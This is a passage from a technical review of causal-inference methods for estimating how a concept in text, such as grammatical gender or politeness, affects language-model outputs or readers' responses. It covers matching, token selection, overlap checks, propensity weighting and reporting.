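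A more basic limitation of the simulations is that nothing residualising removes could act as a confounder, because Feldman and colleagues calculated the outcomes from the concept and the residualised embeddings. Real texts could contain such confounders. Suppose 80 percent of the insulting responses oppose the ban and 20 percent of the others do. Stance is then a confounder, but residualising subtracts the average difference in stance between the two groups along with the insults. A linear regression on the concept and the residualised numbers would give the same effect as no adjustment, since those numbers no longer correlate with the concept. The random forests that Feldman and colleagues use can detect other differences between the groups, but the simulations do not show how much of this confounding they would remove.

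### Selecting tokens

Zhang and Cai keep a small set of tokens instead of transforming an embedding, so a reader can see which tokens the adjustment includes. One network assigns each token in a clinical note a value between 0 and 1 that determines how much of that token to keep. Other networks predict the treatment and the outcome from what remains. The training rewards accurate predictions and penalises keeping many tokens.

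A further penalty guards against discarding confounders. Suppose doctors give confused patients more treatment, and confused patients also recover less often. If the selection drops the word "confused", these patients will receive more treatment and recover less often than the model predicts, so the two prediction errors will be related. Zhang and Cai measure this dependence with HSIC, a statistic that is zero only when two quantities are independent. Under their assumptions, dependence between the errors proves that the selected tokens are not sufficient, but the tokens may be insufficient even when the errors are independent.

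They report better overlap and more stable estimates than existing methods, in partly simulated data and for patients at risk of sepsis in a large hospital database. But the method would need changes to work for a concept that the text itself expresses. The training rewards tokens that predict the treatment, and for politeness the best such token is "please". A selection that revealed the concept completely would also pass the check for dependence, because the error in predicting the concept would be zero for every text, and a constant is independent of everything.

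### Matching real texts to estimate effects on a model

Matching avoids estimating propensities. It approximates the individual effect of changing text x to the concept value c₁ by the difference

f(m(x)) − f(x)

where m(x) is the most similar text with the value c₁. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues compare this approach with edits written by a language model.

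The estimate depends on how we define similarity. Suppose we want to know the effect of good service on the output for a review that praises the lobster and the decor but calls the waiter rude. A good match is a review that praises the atmosphere, the pizza and the service, because it shares the original's opinions of the food and decor and differs on service, even though it shares few words with the original. Ordinary embeddings might rank a review with the same dish and a different opinion of the decor as more similar. The researchers therefore trained an embedding for matching. They used ChatGPT to edit the training reviews, sometimes changing the intended concept and sometimes a different one. Training moved each review closer to its correct edits and to real reviews with the same values for the other concepts, and further from the rest. Matching doesn't need ChatGPT after training, so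 it is up to 1,000 times faster than generating edits.

They tested both approaches on *CEBaB*, using five models that predict a review's star rating. The reference effects in *CEBaB* come from human edits. The table gives the average error over 24 concept changes and three distance measures, and lower is better. The last column averages over ten matches or ten edits for each review.

| Source of the comparison text | One text | Ten texts |
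|---|---|---|
| Edit by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, given examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match from the specially trained embedding | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the same other concept values | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Match on the propensity | 0.70 | 0.57 |

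Generated edits were clearly better than matches, the opposite of the later result on *LIBERTy*. Averaging over several matches helped because the quirks of individual reviews partly cancel out. For one classifier, the error was lowest with around 20 matches, and with 100 it was as high as with one, because added matches resemble the original less and less.

Matching on the propensity did worse than choosing matches at random. The researchers calculated the propensity with a classifier that predicts the concept from the review. This score mostly reflects how clearly the review expresses its concept value, so two reviews with similar scores can have different contexts. This problem is probably another form of the apparent positivity violation.

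In a further test, adding the human edits to the pool of candidates reduced the error of the specially trained embedding from 0.52 to 0.09, well below that of any generated edit. Most of the earlier error therefore came from a lack of good counterfactuals in the pool, not from poor matching. The pool contained only about 730 reviews. Four concepts with three values each allow 81 combinations, or nine reviews per combination on average, and real reviews are not spread evenly across them. For some reviews, the pool had no candidate with the right values.

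Gat and colleagues reduced the overlap further in a second benchmark, which measures how a writer's age, gender or job affects a model's judgement of a tweet's stance. They allowed matches only from tweets about other subjects, so a tweet about feminism might be compared with one about climate change. The error was 0.59 when the trained embedding chose the matches and 0.66 when they were chosen at random, so similarity hardly helped. ChatGPT's edits had an error of 0.39, but the comparison may have favoured ChatGPT because a related model, GPT-4, wrote the reference edits. When the pool of possible matches included those reference edits, matching had an error of 0.10.

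The paper also proves that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always rank the effects of concepts correctly if the comparison texts give the same expected output as true counterfactuals. Matched texts can meet this condition only if the pool contains suitable texts.

However, a search for the nearest text always returns something, even when no suitable text exists. In the example where all home sentences have feminine nouns, the nearest masculine sentence to any home sentence is about the workplace. Matching therefore uses 0.60 for the missing output and gives an average effect of 0.25, as one of the earlier calculations did. If matched sentences had to share a context label, no home sentence would have a match. The estimate would then be 0.10, but only for sentences about the workplace.

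## Measuring overlap and restricting the claim to where it holds

In the example where all home sentences have feminine nouns, the missing combination is easy to see because every sentence is labelled "workplace" or "home". Real texts rarely have such labels, so a researcher usually has to estimate the propensities to find out where both concept values occur.

### Checking for overlap

The check has four steps:

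1. Remove the tokens that express the concept from every text.
2. Train a classifier to predict the concept value from the rest, and apply it only to texts outside its training data.
3. Plot the predicted propensities, with a separate curve for each concept value.
4. Look for ranges that contain only one value, and read the texts there.

In "La programadora talentosa escribió el código", step 1 removes the gender from the first article, the noun and the adjective. If "la" remains, the classifier can predict a feminine noun almost perfectly, which produces the apparent positivity violation that Gui and Veitch describe. Deleting the whole noun is also a mistake, because the classifier then can't learn that "puente" is always masculine. Putting every noun in its dictionary form removes the gender but keeps the lemma.

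If overlap is good, the two curves cover the same range, though their heights may differ. A peak near zero that contains only feminine sentences suggests a positivity violation. The violation is probably real if those sentences are all about childbirth, but if they have nothing in common, the classifier may have learned chance patterns.

A weak classifier can hide a violation. In the example where all home sentences have feminine nouns, masculine nouns make up 40 percent of the corpus. A classifier that can't distinguish home from work gives every sentence a propensity of 0.40, and the plot shows perfect overlap. Testing the classifier on contexts known to be one-sided can help catch this problem. If it gives a masculine noun a propensity of 0.40 in sentences about giving birth, its other propensities are not trustworthy either.

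An overfitted classifier can make positivity appear violated when it holds. In a partly simulated experiment, Zhang and Cai assigned treatments at random, with probabilities that depended on whether a clinical note contained certain words related to infection. Two existing methods that used the whole note estimated propensities below 0.03 or above 0.97 for 29 and 31 percent of patients, respectively. Their own method, which selected a few tokens from each note, gave such extreme estimates for 11 percent.

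They also analysed real treatments. With 42 structured variables, such as age and blood pressure, 8 percent of the propensities were extreme. Adding the notes raised this to 20 percent, and selecting tokens from the notes lowered it to zero. The drop to zero is an improvement only if the selection kept every confounder, since discarding a confounder that strongly predicts the treatment would also make the extreme propensities disappear.

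*Posterior Predictive Treatment Assignment for Estimating Causal Effects with Limited Overlap* (2017) points out that researchers judge overlap from estimated propensities as though these were known. Repeating the overlap check with several classifiers shows how much the result depends on which one is used.

The paired estimator doesn't use propensities, but the check is still useful for edited texts because it identifies contexts where the edit produces a combination people rarely write. The researcher can then report the effect in those contexts separately.

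### The cost of rare combinations

The inverse-propensity weights show how much a near-violation costs a researcher who has to work with existing texts. Let p be the propensity of the value c₁ in some context. Texts with c₁ occur there with probability p and have a weight of 1/p, while texts with c₀ occur with probability 1 − p and have a weight of 1/(1 − p). The mean squared weight in that context is therefore

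p × (1/p)² + (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p))² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p)

| Propensity p | Mean squared weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.03 | 34.4 |
| 0.01 | 101 |

If outputs vary equally around their expected values, this variation adds variance to the estimate in proportion to the mean squared weight. A context with a propensity of 0.01 therefore requires about 25 times as many texts as one with a propensity of 0.5 to reach the same precision.

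Zhang and Cai also report the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Take the earlier corpus of 1,000 sentences, in which 400 workplace sentences and five home sentences have masculine nouns. The weights are 1.25 and 100, so the effective sample size is

(400 × 1.25 + 5 × 100)² / (400 × 1.25² + 5 × 100²) ≈ 20

The 405 masculine sentences provide about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. Counterfactual pairs avoid this loss because each context contributes one equally weighted difference.

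### The isolated effect

The mean squared weight is also part of a method for judging how wrong an estimate could be. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, developed it for the responses of human readers. They call the concept the focal language and everything else in the text the non-focal language. The isolated effect is

E[Y(1, Z*) − Y(0, Z*)]

where Y(c, z) is a reader's response to a text with concept value c and context z, and the contexts Z* come from a target distribution that the researcher chooses. This is the average effect as defined at the start, with a reader's response in place of the model's output.

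The method requires the text to contain all confounders, which it does if researchers assign texts to readers at random. This condition is easier to meet for a model's output, since only the text and any sampling noise affect it.

The estimator combines two models. One predicts the outcome, g(c, z), and the other predicts the propensity. If the target population is the corpus itself, the estimate is

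(1/n) Σ [g(1, zᵢ) − g(0, zᵢ)] + (1/n) Σ γᵢ [Yᵢ − g(cᵢ, zᵢ)]

where γᵢ is the inverse-propensity weight, with a minus sign for texts with the concept value 0. The first part is the predicted effect, and the second uses the prediction errors to correct it. The estimator is doubly robust, which means that it is correct on average if either the outcome model or the weights are correct.

The original workplace and home example shows how the correction works. Suppose the outcome model ignores context and predicts 0.54 for every masculine noun and 0.26 for every feminine one. The predicted effect is 0.28, far above the true 0.10.

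| Sentences | Number | Error of prediction | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine, workplace | 40 | 0.06 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Masculine, home | 10 | −0.24 | 5 | −12 |
| Feminine, workplace | 10 | 0.24 | −5 | −12 |
| Feminine, home | 40 | −0.06 | −1.25 | 3 |

The products add up to −18. Dividing by 100 sentences gives a correction of −0.18, and the estimate becomes 0.10. If the outcome model had been right instead, all the errors would have been zero, and wrong weights would not have affected the estimate.

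### Fidelity, overlap and the robustness value

Neither model can use the whole context, so both rely on a shorter representation of it, such as an embedding. Lin and colleagues consider the overlap assumption reasonable because a representation that leaves out part of the context can't fully determine the concept. But the part left out may contain confounders. They therefore measure two properties of the representation:

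- Fidelity, σ² = E[(Y − g)²], is the mean squared error of the outcome model.
- Overlap, ν² = E[γ²], is the mean squared weight.

Smaller values are better for both, despite their names. A richer representation tends to lower σ² but raise ν², the same trade-off that Feldman and colleagues describe for embeddings. If a model's output involves no random sampling, a perfect outcome model with access to the whole text would have a σ² of zero, so any error comes from what the representation or the outcome model misses.

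The two quantities limit omitted-variable bias, the error that results from leaving confounders out of the representation:

|estimate − true effect| ≤ σ ν C_Y C_D

The researcher has to supply the last two numbers. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the omitted language would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which including that language would raise ν².

Suppose σ is 0.5 and every propensity is 0.5, so ν is 2. If the omitted language would explain 4 percent of the remaining variation and raise ν² by 1 percent, C_Y is 0.2 and C_D is 0.1. The bias is then at most 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If every propensity were 0.01 instead, ν would be about 10 and the limit would be about 0.10, which is enough to cancel an effect of 0.10.

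The robustness value is the absolute value of the estimate divided by σν. It shows how large the product C_Y C_D would have to be before the bias could change the sign of the effect. For an estimate of 0.10, the robustness value is 0.10 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. It doesn't account for sampling error, so an estimate can have a high robustness value and a confidence interval that includes zero.

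### Tests on reviews and weight-loss posts

Lin and colleagues first tested the method on Amazon reviews, divided into five groups of 1,000. They simulated the number of "helpful" votes as a linear function of ten word categories, such as words about home and "netspeak" (internet slang), plus noise. They treated each category in turn as the concept and gave the estimator two to nine of the others as context. As they added categories, the estimates generally moved towards the true effect. The prediction error fell and ν² rose, but the robustness value also rose, so in these data the gain in fidelity outweighed the loss of overlap. For several concepts, however, the estimates came no closer to the truth until the context included about five categories.

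When the outcome was nonlinear, adding more context eventually made the estimate worse. The robustness value for netspeak stayed about the same up to six categories and then dropped sharply, while the estimate began to move away from the true effect. Adding the last category sharply increased ν². The six-category representation may have been the best here, even though the outcome depended on every category.

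The second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. Dhawan, Cotta and colleagues (2024), in *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data*, had collected posts from before December 2022 and used language models to extract which drug the writer took and whether they lost at least 5 percent of their body weight. In a clinical trial, the share of patients who lost that much was 10.11 percentage points higher with tirzepatide than with semaglutide. An uncorrected comparison of the posts gave −33.56 points, which has the wrong sign. The best method they tried gave 9.06, though they had tuned it on this comparison.

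Lin and colleagues divided the posts into five groups of 1,012 and tried 11 representations of the remaining text, including word categories, embeddings and seven attributes extracted by a language model. To improve overlap, they estimated the effect only for posts about one of the drugs. Almost all the estimates had the correct sign, but every 95 percent confidence interval included both the trial result and zero, so the data could not show which representation was best or that the drugs differed.

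The overlap measure was more informative. The MPNet embedding had a much higher ν² than any other representation, although embeddings from BERT and RoBERTa have the same number of dimensions. Compressing the MPNet and RoBERTa embeddings to 200 dimensions improved their overlap, left fidelity about the same and moved both estimates into the trial's confidence interval. Some other estimates of ν² were negative, which is impossible for a mean of squares. The researchers attribute this to estimation noise.

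SenteCon-Empath, which uses a language model to help score a text on a list of word categories, had one of the two highest robustness values and the estimate closest to the trial's. To judge whether it was robust enough, the researchers dropped categories such as exercise and healing, and separately masked the drug names, body weights and words like "loss" in the posts. Omissions of this size could bias the estimate, but not by enough to change its sign. The test addresses bias in the estimate but not its wide confidence interval.

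The drug test also gives indirect evidence about the effects of wording. The treatment was taking the drug, and the drug's name in a post only recorded that the writer had taken it. People also wrote the posts after starting treatment, so the remaining text could reflect the drug's effects as well as what led the writer to take it.

### Remedies and the questions they answer

If overlap is poor, a researcher can choose a population in which it is better. Suppose half of the sentences are about work and half about home, masculine nouns make up 80 percent of the first half and 1 percent of the second, and the effect of gender is 0.10 at work and 0.02 at home. The common remedies then have these targets:

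| Population | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All sentences | 0.060 |
| Sentences that already have a masculine noun | 0.099 |
| Sentences that already have a feminine noun | 0.033 |
| Sentences with propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 (trimming) | 0.100 |
| All sentences, weighted by overlap | 0.095 |

All five numbers are correct, but each answers a different question.

**Texts that already have the value.** *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity* (2023) points out that restricting the claim to these texts still requires a positivity assumption. For the effect among masculine sentences, feminine nouns must occur in every context where masculine ones do, but not the reverse. If no home sentence had a masculine noun, this effect would still be 0.10, because the masculine sentences would all be about work, but the effect among feminine sentences would be unknown.

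Researchers often trim the data by excluding units with propensities outside 0.1 to 0.9. In the example, this removes every home sentence, or half the corpus. The result is easier to understand if the researcher can describe the remaining texts in words, such as "sentences about work", rather than only by a range of propensities. Zhang and Cai object that trimming discards valid cases if the extreme propensities come from an overfitted classifier.

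**Overlap weights.** Instead of a sharp cutoff, overlap weights give each context a weight of p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. In practice, texts with c₁ get a weight of 1 − p and texts with c₀ a weight of p, so no weight can exceed 1. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, compare them with two alternatives, matching weights and entropy weights. They conclude that all three target the population with sufficient overlap and are preferable when violations are moderate or extreme. The three do not weight that population identically, as these weights relative to a context with a propensity of 0.5 show:

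| Propensity | Overlap | Matching | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The three averages can differ if the effect varies between contexts. Their common population is also hard to describe because it depends on how often writers use each value.

Another option, mentioned in *A Causal Research Pipeline and Tutorial for Psychologists and Social Scientists* (2022), is not to adjust for variables that contribute to the violation. This keeps the original population but may bring back the confounding. In the original example, ignoring whether a sentence is about work or home would return the estimate to 0.28. Researchers who want to keep both the population and the adjustment can report bounds instead of a single number.

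A researcher with counterfactual pairs can calculate any of these averages by weighting the individual effects. Each pair already includes both outputs, so the weights only determine how much each context counts.

### When correlated language belongs in the effect

All these remedies try to separate the concept from its context, but some questions are about both together. In an earlier paper about human readers, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, estimated what they call the natural effect:

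E[Y | C = 1] − E[Y | C = 0]

This is the quantity the unpaired estimator gives. It was chosen because optimism, for example, nearly always occurs with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism alone may be hard to interpret.

In the original workplace and home example, the natural effect of gender is 0.28 and the isolated effect is 0.10. The natural effect is also causal, but in a limited sense. Giving a reader a random text from one group instead of the other changes the expected response by 0.28, but that change is due to everything that differs between the groups, not only gender.

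The natural effect does not require both values to occur in every context. If all home sentences have feminine nouns, the natural effect is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, even though the data do not determine the average effect. Transferring the effect from one collection of texts to another requires a different kind of overlap. Text-Transport weights each text by its probability in the new collection divided by its probability in the old one. Any text that could occur in the new collection must therefore be possible in the old one, which would rule out a transfer from technical manuals to Shakespeare's poetry.

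Lin and colleagues used the method to study which features make people label a comment as hate speech. On Reddit, netspeak, words expressing insight and words about family had no significant effect. When they transferred the estimates to the social network Gab, all three made the label significantly less likely, which was consistent with estimates directly from labelled Gab comments. The natural effect can thus depend strongly on the collection of texts, partly because the accompanying language differs, as with profanity, which is harsher on Gab than on Reddit.

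The natural effect describes how a language model's outputs differ between two kinds of text that users send. The isolated effect better measures whether the model responds to the concept itself.

### What to report

Readers need four facts to interpret an average effect:

- **The population.** "Spanish sentences" is too vague if the estimate covers only news sentences with nouns for people. When Dhawan and colleagues simulated biased selection in data from a marketing experiment, their estimate changed from 5.23 to −3.49 percentage points. The true effect was 6.09.
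- **The share of contexts excluded.** This should include contexts that the researcher ruled out before the analysis, such as sentences with nouns for things.
- **The range of propensities.** The report should give the range before and after any trimming, for each concept value, and describe the classifier and the tokens removed from its input.
- **The failed edits.** These include edits that the editor declared impossible and those that a later check rejected, with separate counts for each direction of change.

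Failed edits matter because they are unlikely to be random. An editor will probably fail most often where the new value fits the context badly, so dropping the failures trims the sample without a stated threshold. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 sentences, excludes 120 for extreme propensities and loses another 70 to failed edits. The average effect in the remaining 810 pairs is 0.10. If the output is a probability and nothing is known about the missing outputs, the average effect for all 1,000 sentences could lie anywhere in a range 0.19 wide. That range runs from about −0.01 to 0.18 if the excluded originals have outputs near 0.5 and are evenly split between the two values.
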